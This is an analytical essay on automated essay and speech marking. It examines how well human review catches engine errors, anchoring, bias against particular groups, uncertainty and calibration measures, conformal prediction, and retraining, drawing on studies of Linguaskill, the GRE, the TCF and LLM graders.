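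The boards might think a second mark on every script is worth the price. To save money as well, they would have to let examiners skip some scripts or spend less time on each. An examiner who checked the engine's mark in half the time it takes to mark a script afresh would cost half as much per answer.

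## How many of the machine's errors does human review catch?

It costs less for an examiner to check the engine's mark than to mark the answer afresh, but the saving is worth little if wrong marks get through. Review corrects a wrong mark only if the answer reaches an examiner, the examiner disagrees with the engine, and the organisation acts on the disagreement. If half of the wrong marks reach an examiner, examiners object to 80 per cent of those, and the organisation acts on 90 per cent of the objections, review corrects only 36 per cent of the wrong marks.

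### How reliable is one examiner?

Xu and colleagues report two studies of how reliably Linguaskill's examiners mark speaking. In a trial with five examiners and 60 candidates, a single examiner's mark had a reliability coefficient of .91 on the whole test and between .84 and .91 on its five parts. In the second study, three examiners independently marked 204 tests, and the coefficient was .90. The coefficient is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between candidates. The rest, about a tenth, comes from the examiners.

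A figure of .91 overstates the examiners' accuracy, because Linguaskill puts beginners and fluent speakers on one scale. If the candidates' abilities varied half as much, the same examiners making the same errors would get a figure of about .72. By a rough calculation, their typical error of 0.3 points puts between a fifth and a quarter of candidates at the wrong CEFR level, nearly always a neighbouring one. Two examiners would give the same candidate different levels about three times in ten.

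When an examiner overrules the engine, the new mark is usually more accurate. The engine's typical error was 0.64 points, about twice the examiner's. If the two errors are unrelated and follow bell curves, the examiner's mark is closer to the truth on about 70 per cent of tests. That share should be higher on tests that the routing rules pick out, where the engine is weaker, although a bad recording makes marking harder for a person too.

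Whether an examiner notices an error also depends on the size of the error and on the tolerance. In an invented example, examiners give an essay the right mark 60 per cent of the time, a mark one point too low 20 per cent of the time, and a mark one point too high 20 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance that an examiner's mark differs from the engine's by more than the tolerance.

| Engine's mark is too high by | Half-point tolerance | One-point tolerance |
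|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 0% |
| One point | 80% | 20% |
| Two points | 100% | 80% |
| Three points | 100% | 100% |

Human review catches gross errors whether the tolerance is one point or half a point. With the one-point tolerance, it misses four out of five one-point errors, which are by far the most common kind. The half-point tolerance catches most of them but also flags 40 per cent of the essays that the engine marked correctly.

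### When the examiner sees the engine's mark

Those figures assume that examiners mark without seeing the engine's mark. A quick check requires them to see it, and their own marks may then drift towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. If examiners settle halfway between the engine's mark and the mark they would have given alone, a two-point error produces a difference of only one point, which a one-point tolerance allows. The average gap between examiners and engine also halves, so the engine appears to improve in the monitoring statistics only because the examiners have moved towards its marks.

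How strongly this happens in marking is uncertain. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with business-school marking experience wrote their own checklists and graded a sample of answers before seeing the automated marks. Their marks had a rank correlation of only .54 with the automated ones. Yet after seeing the automated marks, they rated 96 per cent of them acceptable or mainly acceptable, and on 74 per cent of the assignments they preferred the automated mark or thought it as good as their own.

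One innocent explanation is that several marks can be defensible for one answer, and the graders themselves gave different scores. They had also committed to their own marks first, so the result does not prove anchoring. It does suggest that asking "Is this mark acceptable?" is a poor way to find errors, because people rarely say no.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), a randomised trial, found no evidence of anchoring among peer reviewers. It compared reviewers who scored a weaker version of a paper and then revised their scores for a better version with a control group that scored only the better version. Anchoring would have kept the revised scores too low, but the chance that a control score was higher than a revised score was 50.5 per cent for the overall score and 48.6 per cent for the evaluation score, where 50 per cent means no difference. However, these reviewers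 were revising their own scores after the paper had visibly improved. An examiner who sees a machine's mark on an unchanged essay has less reason to move away from it.

*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) came closer to real marking. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones marked 50 English essays alone, then saw the engine's marks, confidence and explanations, and could revise their own marks. This order preserves an independent first mark. But a test for anchoring, where markers shift towards the engine's mark, also needs some deliberately wrong engine marks and a comparison group that re-marks the essays without seeing the engine's marks.

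There is a case for blind marking even if the size of the effect is unknown. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) suggests holding back the AI's decision until the end to limit both anchoring and automation bias. Texas does not show its examiners the engine's marks. Blind marking requires a full reading of every reviewed answer, so an organisation that uses it gives up the half-price check. As a compromise, it could have a random share of reviewers mark blind and compare how often each group's marks differ from the engine's. Including marks known to be wrong in the reviewers' work would measure the same effect more directly.

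*The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) describes a cheaper procedure for conversational examinations. The instructor sees the AI's scores for 15 exchanges and clicks "Agree" or "Disagree" on each, and the AI then marks the whole cohort. If the AI were wrong on one exchange in ten, those 15 would contain no errors about 21 per cent of the time, and even an instructor who never missed a mistake would then approve it. The instructor can still override scores afterwards, but will already have seen them.

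### Errors that examiners and engine share

Blind marking keeps the engine's mark from influencing the examiner, but an engine trained on examiners' marks may still have learned their errors. If both give long essays too many marks, for example, comparing the two marks cannot expose the error, however tight the tolerance.

In *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, Amorim et al. (2018) studied how this kind of error gets into an engine. They collected essays with examiners' scores and the comments justifying them, and used the comments to estimate each examiner's bias. They found that this bias plays an important role in automated scoring, and proposed leaving essays with suspect scores out of the training sample. That should help with prejudices that show up in comments, but a preference that nearly all examiners share and none thinks worth mentioning would remain in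 the training data.

Xu and colleagues instead conclude from the same dependence that an engine trained on human marks "cannot outperform the best examiners in the training sample". This is probably too pessimistic about random error. An engine fitted to thousands of marks from many examiners averages out their individual quirks, which is how Page's program could predict the average of six examiners better than two or three people did. But the engine keeps any errors the examiners share, and an extra examiner from the same pool is likely to make them too.

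Where examiners agree poorly, an engine can even produce plausible marks without judging quality. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared AI marks for physics essays with 300 human marks, which averaged 66.3 with a standard deviation of 6.1. Without help, the AI averaged 52.4, and its marks were far more spread out. When the researchers gave it five marked example essays, its average rose to 64.0 and its spread shrank to 4.3, below the examiners'. They warn that an engine can match the human average and spread by learning what marks to expect, without telling good essays from bad ones. An engine that gave every essay 64 would typically be about 6.5 marks from an examiner, so its marks would look plausible to a reviewer.

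### Errors outside the answers reviewed

Some designs leave whole classes of error unreviewed. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) describes a system that marks handwritten university exams without human intervention, then emails students their results and asks them to reply only if a recognition error would worsen their grade, so nobody reviews errors in a student's favour. In Texas, a review cannot lower a score, and the state's random sample left out answers that had received automatic zeros.

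A random sample of everything is the obvious remedy, but it is weak against rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 has a fault, the chance that 500 random checks include at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

and the examiner must still notice it. If examiners notice half of the faults they see, the chance falls to 22 per cent. In the table, the first figure in each pair assumes that examiners notice every fault, and the second that they notice half.

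| Answers with the fault | 500 checks | 3,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% / 92% | Nearly 100% / nearly 100% | Nearly 100% / nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% / 22% | 95% / 78% | Nearly 100% / 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% / 2% | 26% / 14% | 63% / 39% |

These are the chances of finding a single case, and the others would still need correcting. If one in every thousand of 100,000 answers has a fault, 100 candidates have a wrong mark, and 500 random checks would correct an average of 0.5 of those marks. Random checks are still useful because one strange mark can prompt somebody to search for others like it. An organisation that treats the mark as ordinary disagreement learns nothing from it, which may be what happened in Massachusetts. If 500 checks find no fault, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, or 600 of the 100,000 answers.

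Random samples are much better at finding a small, steady bias. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the AI's marks for handwritten university exams correlated with human marks at .97 but averaged 0.68 marks higher, even though the AI had three structured rubric files. No examiner could spot a bias that small on one script. But if the differences between AI and human marks typically vary by 1.5 marks around their average, blind re-marking of 100 random scripts would measure the bias to within about 0.3, and the organisation could subtract it from everyone's mark. The paper recommends human marking for students near grade boundaries, where a small bias can change the grade. That protects those students, but subtracting a steady bias costs less.

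### Choosing which answers to check

An organisation can choose answers for human marking where a human mark is likely to matter most, rather than reading every answer or a random sample. Yaman Kumar Singla and colleagues tested this in *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems*, using a simulated oral interview run by the company Second Language Testing. Most of the candidates were Filipino school leavers and graduates. The exam had eight versions, each with six questions and about 7,200 speakers, and the six marks together determined a candidate's overall result.

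Their method starts from a table of how past engine marks compared with human ones. In their example, when the engine gives "low B1", the human mark is also low B1 in 61 per cent of cases, high B1 in 27 per cent and low B2 in 11 per cent. For each answer, the method calculates how much each possible human mark would change the candidate's overall result, and multiplies each change by its probability. The total is the expected "reward" of sending the answer to an examiner, and answers with a larger reward are more likely to be selected.

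Singla and colleagues compared this with random selection and with a simpler rule that tends to pick the kinds of engine mark that have often been wrong. An engine built on BERT gave 66 per cent of candidates the right overall result on its own. With human review, that share rose as follows.

| Answers that examiners mark | Random choice | Often-wrong marks first | Largest expected reward first |
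|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| 20% | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| 40% | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| 80% | 93% | 93% | 95% |

When examiners marked 30 per cent of answers, the reward method added about 20 percentage points on average across five engines, compared with 12 for the simpler rule and 9 for random choice. The fifth engine was artificial, with errors that the researchers had placed at random, and on that one the simpler rule did slightly better. On the four real engines, the simpler rule was hardly better than random choice.

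The experiment assumes that examiners are always right, because the human mark replaces the engine's and counts as correct whenever the method selects an answer. If the examiners' marks gave the right overall result for only 80 per cent of candidates, sending them 100 whole tests at random would add 14 correct results to the engine's 66, rather than 34. Choosing well would still beat choosing at random, but every figure in the table would be lower.

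The method also uses only the engine's marks, not the answers themselves. It is good at finding a mark that is out of line with the candidate's other marks, but a candidate who recites a memorised template six times and gets six generous marks has no outlier. The errors most likely to come from coaching would therefore rarely be flagged.

The statistical guarantee comes from a second, smaller sample of candidates, and Singla and colleagues found that 200 were enough for a stable estimate. They calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval for the accuracy of the combined marking and report its lower end, so true accuracy should rarely be below the reported figure. But the second sample favours candidates whose marks the engine is most likely to have right, which would make the estimate too high unless the calculation corrected for it, and they describe no correction. The guarantee also covers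 only average accuracy, measured against human marks. A fault affecting one candidate in 1,000 would appear in a sample of 200 only about 18 per cent of the time.

### Errors that fall on one group

A fault that is rare overall can be common in one group of candidates. After the GMAT adopted IntelliMetric, a British candidate complained that the engine might penalise essays in non-American English. *Fairness of Automated Essay Scoring of GMAT AWA* (Guo, 2009), an investigation for GMAC, used 2006 data on 104,332 candidates. For each of six groups, Guo took 300 people at random and matched them with 300 from a comparison group on ten characteristics, including examiners' marks for their essays, other GMAT scores, age and degree subject.

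| Group, and whom Guo compared it with | Gap in examiners' marks | Gap in engine's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-US English speakers, with US English speakers | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Second-language speakers, with native speakers | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Women, with men | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Asian American, with white American | +0.01 | about +0.1 |
| African American, with white American | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| Latino, with white American | +0.02 | +0.02 |

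Guo concluded that the engine treated all six groups fairly. The study's text gives the Asian American gap as 0.01, but the engine's averages were 5.1 and 5.0, and the significance test fits a gap near 0.1 much better. Even a gap of 0.1 is small on a six-point scale, and the British candidate's worry looks unfounded. With 300 pairs, each gap is uncertain by about 0.1 either way.

Two choices weaken the wider conclusion. Guo excluded candidates whose essays had gone to adjudication, because the engine had little or no influence on their final scores. But those were the essays on which the engine and the examiner were more than a point apart, so the study left out the engine's largest disagreements with examiners. Guo also assumed that the examiners were unbiased, so the study could not detect any bias they shared with the engine.

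The groups were also broad enough to hide large errors. If the engine overrated one second-language speaker in ten by 0.45 points, the average for all second-language speakers would rise by less than 0.05, well within the study's margin of error. ETS found a 0.45-point gap on GRE issue essays from mainland China by looking at countries separately. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, report almost identical human and machine averages for most other groups. Wendler and Bridgeman mention research from 1999 that had already found e-rater overrating Chinese speakers and underrating Arabic and Spanish speakers.

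The overall figures did not reveal this. On issue essays, e-rater's scores correlated more closely with examiners' scores than a second examiner's did in every gender and ethnic group, but correlation ignores severity. In ETS's later sample, about 4,000 of the 101,000 essays came from China, so a gap of 0.45 points moved the overall average by less than 0.02. An engine could pass every check on the whole population and still misjudge nearly all the candidates from one country.

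Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, concluded that the check score and its tolerance had prevented harm to candidates' reported scores. That is plausible with a tolerance of half a point, but "harm" here means a departure from the scores examiners alone would have given. They also found that examiners applied conditional rules and that the structure of the mark scale strongly influenced them, while the engine simply added up weighted features. Some of the gap between the engine's scores and the examiners' could therefore come from the examiners.

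To look for causes of extreme disagreement between the engine and the examiners, ETS had experts re-mark 313 argument essays and 90 issue essays where it had occurred. Nobody re-marked a matching set of essays on which the engine and the examiners agreed, so the re-marking could not show whether both were wrong when they agreed.

Adjudication gives less protection against the engine's errors once the engine's mark counts toward the final score, as it most likely does on the GRE now. If ETS averages marks that are within half a point of each other, the engine can move an essay's score by up to a quarter of a point without a second examiner seeing it, and rounding to the nearest half point could double that. For a group that the engine overrates, most of these small shifts would raise the score.

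Williamson recommends monitoring people and AI in combination. For groups of test-takers, this means testing the final scores as well as the engine's. If engine and examiner marks typically differ by 0.7 points, about 200 extra blind markings per group would be enough to measure a gap to within 0.1 points. These markings would have to include essays on which the engine and the first examiner agreed. A large test could easily afford this, but detecting a bias shared by all its examiners would still require evidence from outside the test, such as students' later coursework.

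## Does human review resolve the machine's uncertainty?

When an examiner and an engine give an answer different marks, the difference alone does not show which mark is better or what caused it. The examiners' marks may be noisy, the answer may be unlike those the engine was trained on, or the engine may make the same mistake on every answer of that kind. If the engine's confidence determines which answers examiners see, human review deals well with unfamiliar answers and less well with noise. It corrects few of the engine's consistent mistakes, because most of them never reach an examiner.

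### Three causes of a doubtful mark

Examiner noise is disagreement between competent examiners. If half of all examiners would give an essay 3 and the other half 4, an engine can learn at most that both marks are equally likely. More training answers improve its estimate of that split but do not remove the disagreement.

When an answer is unlike those in its training sample, the engine has little basis for its mark. Specialists call this model uncertainty. For example, a speech engine trained on very few Vietnamese speakers still produces a mark for a Vietnamese candidate, and that mark looks like any other. This uncertainty shrinks if examiners mark more answers of the same kind and the developers add them to the training sample.

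A steady error is one the engine repeats with high confidence on answers similar to those it was trained on. E-rater's high marks for GRE essays from mainland China are a likely example, because ETS suspected that the essays contained memorised passages, and these would have resembled the good essays in the training sample.

| Cause | Does a gap between the two marks reveal it? | Does the engine's own confidence reveal it? |
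|---|---|---|
| Examiner noise | It causes gaps, but they look like engine errors | Often, if the engine estimates how examiners' marks spread |
| Unfamiliar answer | Often, if an examiner marks the answer | Yes, if the engine measures distance from its training answers |
| Steady error | Only on average over many answers, and only if examiners do not share it | No |

In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained engines on 27,683 essays, each marked by two examiners, from the TCF, a French test that people take for purposes such as naturalisation and immigration to Canada. The best engine correctly placed only about 40 per cent of the essays at C2, the highest level, and about 56 per cent of those at C1. This looked like a consistent error against the strongest writers, though it could have another cause.

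The researchers then tried the engine on 961 other essays, each marked by between 9 and 55 examiners, and it did much better at C2. They now suspect that examiners struggle to mark C2 consistently, partly because the official descriptions of that level lack detail. Much of what looked like the engine's error was probably inconsistency in the human marks used to judge it. This test took at least 8,649 human markings, which few organisations would pay for routinely.

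### How can an engine estimate its own confidence?

Many neural engines calculate a probability for each possible mark and output the most likely one. If an engine gives a mark of 4 a probability of 50 per cent and a mark of 3 a probability of 45 per cent, the essay is probably borderline. These probabilities are a reasonable guide to how much examiners' marks would vary, but they don't reliably identify unfamiliar answers, because they have to add up to 100 per cent whatever the candidate wrote. A network can give one mark a probability of 95 per cent for an answer unlike anything in its training sample.

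Cambridge's speech engine for Linguaskill used a more direct measure, based on how similar an answer was to the training data. Xu and colleagues trace it to two earlier papers. In 2015 van Dalen, Knill and Gales used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a mark from the marks of similar answers and attaches a variance to each prediction. The variance is large when few marked answers resemble the new one. In the simplest case, where all the marked answers are alike, the share of the original variance that remains after training is

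1 − *s*² × *n* ÷ (*n* + σ²)

Here *s* is the new answer's similarity to the marked ones, from 0 to 1, *n* is the number of marked answers, and σ² is the variance of the noise in one examiner's mark, relative to the original variance. If σ² is 0.5 and *n* is 100, an answer with a similarity of 1 has 0.5 per cent of its original variance left. An answer with a similarity of 0.6 has 64 per cent left, and one with a similarity of 0.1 has 99 per cent left.

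The formula does not include the marks themselves, so the variance would be the same if all 100 examiners' marks were two points too high. It would also be the same whether the examiners had agreed closely or hardly at all, because a single σ² covers every answer. Once developers have fixed its settings, the measure detects only unfamiliar answers.

Gaussian processes also become slow with large samples, because ten times as many training answers need about 1,000 times as much calculation. In 2017 Malinin, Ragni, Knill and Gales therefore trained a neural network to assign low uncertainty to real training answers and high uncertainty to artificial data generated to lie outside the sample. On a Cambridge business English test, it was better than a Gaussian process at choosing which answers to send to examiners. Its weakness is that it learns to recognise only the kinds of unusual data that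 its developers generate.

Developers can also train several networks separately and measure how much their marks differ. The training marks pull the networks towards the same result on familiar answers but not on unfamiliar ones, where their marks tend to vary more. But networks trained on the same examiners' marks will usually share those examiners' mistakes, so they can appear confident when they agree on a wrong mark.

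### Asking a language model several times

An organisation that rents a general-purpose language model usually cannot inspect its training data or internal calculations. It can ask the model to mark the same answer several times and measure how much the marks vary. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, compared 14 ways of doing this, on 14 questions and with 14 language models, using five runs per answer. Four of the measures simply count the marks. Applied to three invented sets of five runs, they give these results:

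| Marks in five runs | Number of different marks | Share of runs without the commonest mark | 1 minus the lead of the commonest mark over the next | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

Entropy rises as the marks spread over more values, so by that measure the last set is the most doubtful. By the measure based on the lead, the most doubtful is the middle set, where two marks are close in frequency. None of the four measures takes account of how far apart the marks are, so 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 counts as no more doubtful than 3, 3, 3, 2, 2. Li and colleagues argue that the distances between marks on such scales are not comparable. That is reasonable for categories like "partly correct", but when an organisation adds marks into a total, a three-point difference is plainly worse than a one-point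 difference.

Entropy had the best average rank on all four of the researchers' tests of effectiveness, one of which was the chance that a wrong mark has a higher uncertainty than a right one. But entropy's average rank was only about fifth out of 14, so other measures often beat it. The ranking changed more from question to question than from model to model. In a closer look at two models, counting marks worked better for the weakest one, while comparing the reasons the model wrote for each mark worked better for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate. An examination board that sets new questions every session would struggle to know in advance which measure to use.

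Five runs is also a small sample. A model that would give a 3 on 70 per cent of runs and a 2 on the rest has a 17 per cent chance of giving the same mark five times and appearing certain. More importantly, Li and colleagues define uncertainty as variation between runs, so a model that gives the same wrong mark every time has an uncertainty of zero.

### Steady marks that miss the degree class

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* tests how much that matters. The project, led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark undergraduate psychology work. According to the University of Cambridge, 125 students at three universities volunteered 761 essays that examiners had already marked.

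When the researchers had 100 essays re-marked over five days, Gemini gave identical marks 99 per cent of the time, Claude 98 per cent and GPT 84 per cent. The models' marks agreed much less with the official ones, even when the researchers combined all three models.

| University | Essays | Same degree class as the examiners | Average gap in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 |
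| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 |

The match rates at the three universities average about half, but Manchester Metropolitan supplied most of the essays, so the rate over all 761 was probably about 44 per cent. A measure of uncertainty based on repeated runs would have been nearly useless here because two of the models almost never changed their marks.

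Disagreement between models would have been a better signal, though a weak one. All three models chose the same class for 56 per cent of the essays. At least 12 per cent of all essays got a unanimous class that differed from the examiners', and that minimum assumes the models were unanimous on every essay where their combined mark matched the official class. An organisation that released unanimous marks and sent the rest to examiners would have released all of those differing marks without review.

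OpRaise attributes part of the mismatch to the models' tendency to mark towards the middle. They marked essays that had received 75 several points lower on average, and essays that had received 50 several points higher. Combining the models did not help. In the University of Cambridge's announcement (2026), Talmi warned that relying heavily on current models would underestimate brilliance.

Some of this pull would occur even with a perfect marker. Suppose the average mark is 60 and two examiners' marks on the same essays correlate at .6. Some of the essays that get 75 from one examiner were lucky, so a second examiner marking all the 75s blind would give them about 69 on average (60 + 0.6 × 15). Essays that got 50 would average 54. OpRaise acknowledges that official marks are imperfect but treats them as the truth when it measures the bias, so its chart of the gaps cannot separate the models'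 error from the examiners' noise.

Two other results are harder to explain by errors in the examiners' marks. On the same assumption, perfect marks would be spread about 77 per cent as widely as one examiner's marks, but Gemini's marks for the Cambridge essays were spread only 47 per cent as widely. The models' marks also rose with an essay's length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity, while the examiners' marks barely did. Random noise would weaken this link in the examiners' marks, but it could not create the link in the models' marks. I expect a confidence score to miss the models' tendency to give elaborate language higher marks, because they do so consistently.

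### Are engines better calibrated than examiners?

An engine is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups marks by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its share of correct marks. If an engine is 80 per cent confident in its marks for 100 essays and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 0.10. The measure is the average gap, weighted by group size.

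On the 961 heavily marked French essays, Wilkens and colleagues report an error of 0.08 for three of their engines and 0.15 for the fourth, against 0.19 for the examiners. They warn against reading this as superhuman performance. One difficulty is that examiners award a level without stating how confident they are. If each level counted as total certainty, their error would be the share of levels they got wrong, which was 35 to 41 per cent for the two examiners sampled from each essay's pool. The 0.19 must therefore come from another comparison, probably of how the levels were distributed, and it may not measure the same thing as an engine's confidence.

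Good calibration is also not enough for routing. An engine that was right on 67 per cent of essays and assigned each one a confidence of 67 per cent would have a calibration error of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to choose which essays to check. In the French study, the engine with the highest exact agreement, 68 per cent, also had the worst calibration. An organisation that releases every mark should probably prefer that engine, while one that routes by confidence might do better with another.

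The study does support routing in another way. Examiners had agreed with each other 78 per cent of the time on average about essays that all four engines marked correctly, but only 63 per cent of the time about essays that all four got wrong. Engines tend to fail where people disagree, so a good estimate of examiner noise would pick out many of the essays that engines get wrong.

It would miss others. The researchers describe an essay whose author wrote "è" for "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem. A French speaker could read it easily, but the engine assigned it a badly wrong level. The engines also cannot recognise off-topic answers. France Éducation international, which runs the test, now uses an engine alongside examiners, partly for that reason.

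### The assumption that examiners are right

Funayama, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Cost and Quality*, use confidence scores to divide the marking of short answers between an engine and examiners. The engine, built on BERT, marks every answer and gives each mark a confidence score. The organisation chooses the largest overall error it will accept. It then uses answers that examiners have already marked to find the confidence threshold that leaves as many answers as possible to the engine within that limit. Examiners mark every new answer whose score falls below the threshold.

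The researchers tried this on ten English-language questions and 17 Japanese ones, with three kinds of confidence: the engine's probability, the variance from a Gaussian process and a "trust score". The last of these compares the distance to the nearest training answer with the same mark, *d*₁, and the distance to the nearest one with a different mark, *d*₂:

trust = *d*₂ ÷ (*d*₁ + *d*₂)

The trust score is 0.75 whether the distances are 2 and 6 or 20 and 60, so an answer far from everything in the training sample can look as safe as an ordinary one. This hardly mattered in the experiments, where the three kinds of confidence did about equally well and the error on new answers stayed close to the chosen limit in most settings. But the new answers came from the same questions as the training answers, so probably few of them were far from the training sample.

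The procedure assumes that trained examiners make no errors. Suppose that examiners mark half of the answers, that the released engine marks have a typical error of 0.2 points, and that the examiners' marks have one of 0.3. If the examiners count as perfect, the overall error is

√(0.5 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.14

and if their errors count too, it is

√(0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.25

An organisation that used the first formula would report little more than half of its real error. The real error may be even larger, since the French results suggest that the answers sent to examiners because of low confidence are often those on which examiners disagree most. A single examiner then replaces one doubtful mark with another. For borderline answers it would make more sense to average two examiners' marks, as Texas does for essays sent to human examiners. One careful examiner may be enough for an answer that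 is merely unusual.

Funayama and colleagues knew that the examiners in their data disagreed, and they compared questions with high and low agreement. At the strictest limit, the engine could keep about twice as many answers on high-agreement questions as on low-agreement ones. On the low-agreement questions, the procedure sent more answers to examiners than necessary. When a careless examiner's mark differed from a correct and confident engine mark, the difference counted as an engine error, which raised the threshold. The researchers expect that in practice an examiner would recheck such cases before anyone set the threshold. This is sensible, but it depends on someone suspecting that the human mark is wrong.

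### Can an organisation guarantee its error rate?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single mark with a set of possible marks, designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Beyond the Score* (2025) applies it to essays. The researchers set aside a calibration sample of marked essays that the engine has not trained on. For each essay, they subtract from 1 the probability that the engine gave to the right mark, so a higher result means a worse prediction.

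Suppose the organisation has 999 calibration essays and wants a rate of 90 per cent. It sorts the results and takes the 900th smallest, say 0.85. For a new essay, the set includes every mark to which the engine gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the engine gives 20 per cent to a 3, 55 to a 4, 20 to a 5 and 5 to a 6, the set is 3, 4 and 5. If it gives 90 per cent to a 4, the set contains only the 4.

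An organisation might release the marks of essays with only one mark in the set and send the others to examiners. The guarantee would not cover the released marks separately, because it applies to all essays together. If 600 of 1,000 essays had one-mark sets, and all of the roughly 100 misses the method allows fell among them, 17 per cent of the released marks would be wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says that people often mistake the stated rate for the probability that a particular set is right. Newer versions of the method aim to give approximate guarantees for each group of candidates. These would suit a test where candidates' first languages are a concern, provided that there are enough marked answers from each group.

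The proof also requires the calibration essays and the new essay to be "exchangeable", as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Roughly, their order must make no difference, as if they had been shuffled together. A new question breaks this condition, and so does an essay template that coaches start selling after the calibration. A board that sets new questions each session would have to mark a new calibration sample every time. The sample need not be enormous, but with fewer than 99 essays the method can guarantee 99 per cent coverage only by returning the whole mark scale.

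The "right" mark here is the one examiners gave, so if examiners overmark long essays, the sets will contain those overgenerous marks at the promised rate.

### What if nobody can explain a bad mark?

Xu and colleagues call Cambridge's uncertainty measure "a meaningful indicator of the reliability" of the engine's mark. Williamson, writing for Ofqual, does not reply to Cambridge directly, but she is more sceptical about model confidence in general. A language model's probabilities describe how likely a word is to come next, not how likely the resulting statement is to be true. Fine-tuning a model to describe its own confidence, or having it evaluate several possible answers, is not always reliable either.

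Her objection is strong against general-purpose language models, and the OpRaise results support it. It is weaker against a measure like Cambridge's, which depends on the distance between an answer and a known training sample. That measure indicates only whether the training sample contained enough similar answers, not whether the mark is right, and Cambridge did not rely on it alone.

Williamson also asks what a board should do if people checking a sample find an inappropriate mark that nobody can explain. Would examiners have to re-mark every answer? An engine's fault, unlike a single examiner's, may have affected every script. The supervisor with the wrongly marked seed scripts in Morley and Walland's imagined example faces the same problem.

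Re-marking everything after one unexplained error could take more human marking than the engine had saved. In the cost example, engine-first marking of 100,000 answers saved 69,000 human markings compared with a single examiner. Examiners had already marked a quarter of the answers, so re-marking the rest would take another 75,000. The board would also have to find the examiners within its usual narrow window.

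I don't think one bad mark should automatically trigger a re-mark of the whole examination. Boards accept that some examiners' marks are wrong, and they don't re-mark everything each time they find one. Checking a sample can put a limit on how many similar errors there are. But the public may not treat human and machine errors alike. Williamson reports Paul Newton's argument that people tolerate random error in examinations better than bias, because random error favours no one. OpRaise's focus groups likewise tolerated variation between human markers more readily than between AI systems.

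An explanation would let the board re-mark only the affected answers. Morley and Walland describe two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, which change parts of an answer and measure the effect on the mark. The tools estimate how much each word contributed, but not how the engine weighed words and phrases in combination. Even a partial explanation may be enough to guide a search. If changing "è" back to "e" moved the French candidate's essay up two levels, the test's organisers could look for every other essay with that spelling. A technical fault that affected answers at random would leave no such pattern, and the board would still face Williamson's question.

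She notes that a fairness problem remains even when the search succeeds, because a person or a different engine would mark the affected candidates by slightly different criteria from those used for everyone else. This objection applies to all routing, and a board can weaken it only by showing that the two sets of marks are equivalent on ordinary answers.

### Does review improve the engine?

In Cambridge's 2020 design for Linguaskill, examiners' marks on the routed answers went back into the training data, so human review could improve the engine as well as correct individual marks. This should quickly reduce the engine's uncertainty about unfamiliar answers. In the Gaussian process example, one marked answer of a new kind reduces the variance for identical answers from 100 per cent to 33, and ten marked answers reduce it to 5. The next candidate with the same accent or style is then less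 likely to need an examiner.

The gain is smaller where the engine was uncertain because examiners mark such answers inconsistently. Extra marks help the engine predict the average examiner's mark, but these answers remain borderline and may still need a human marker. If only one examiner marks each routed answer, the engine also learns from the examiners' least reliable marks.

Human review does little to correct errors that the engine makes consistently. The engine is confident about these marks, so the system releases them without an examiner seeing the answers, and no corrections enter the training data. Retraining could therefore improve the engine on answers it was already uncertain about while leaving its confident mistakes in place. A separate confidence model, like the one Cambridge tested for writing, can learn where the engine tends to go wrong, but only from answers that examiners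 marked regardless of the engine's confidence.

Retraining therefore needs a random sample as well as the doubtful answers, and somebody has to check that the sample doesn't exclude any type of answer. Texas re-marked everything after retraining its engine in 2024, so the candidates whose answers had exposed a weakness could also benefit. Candidates wrongly given an automatic zero probably could not, because the random sample appears to have left out automatic zeros.

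Cambridge expected retraining to reduce the human share of Linguaskill marking but has published no figures showing that it did. An organisation that rents a language model has even less to gain, because the model does not learn from corrected marks unless the organisation fine-tunes it or adds the corrected answers to its instructions. When the supplier replaces the model, the organisation has to repeat any fine-tuning, though it can reuse the marked answers.
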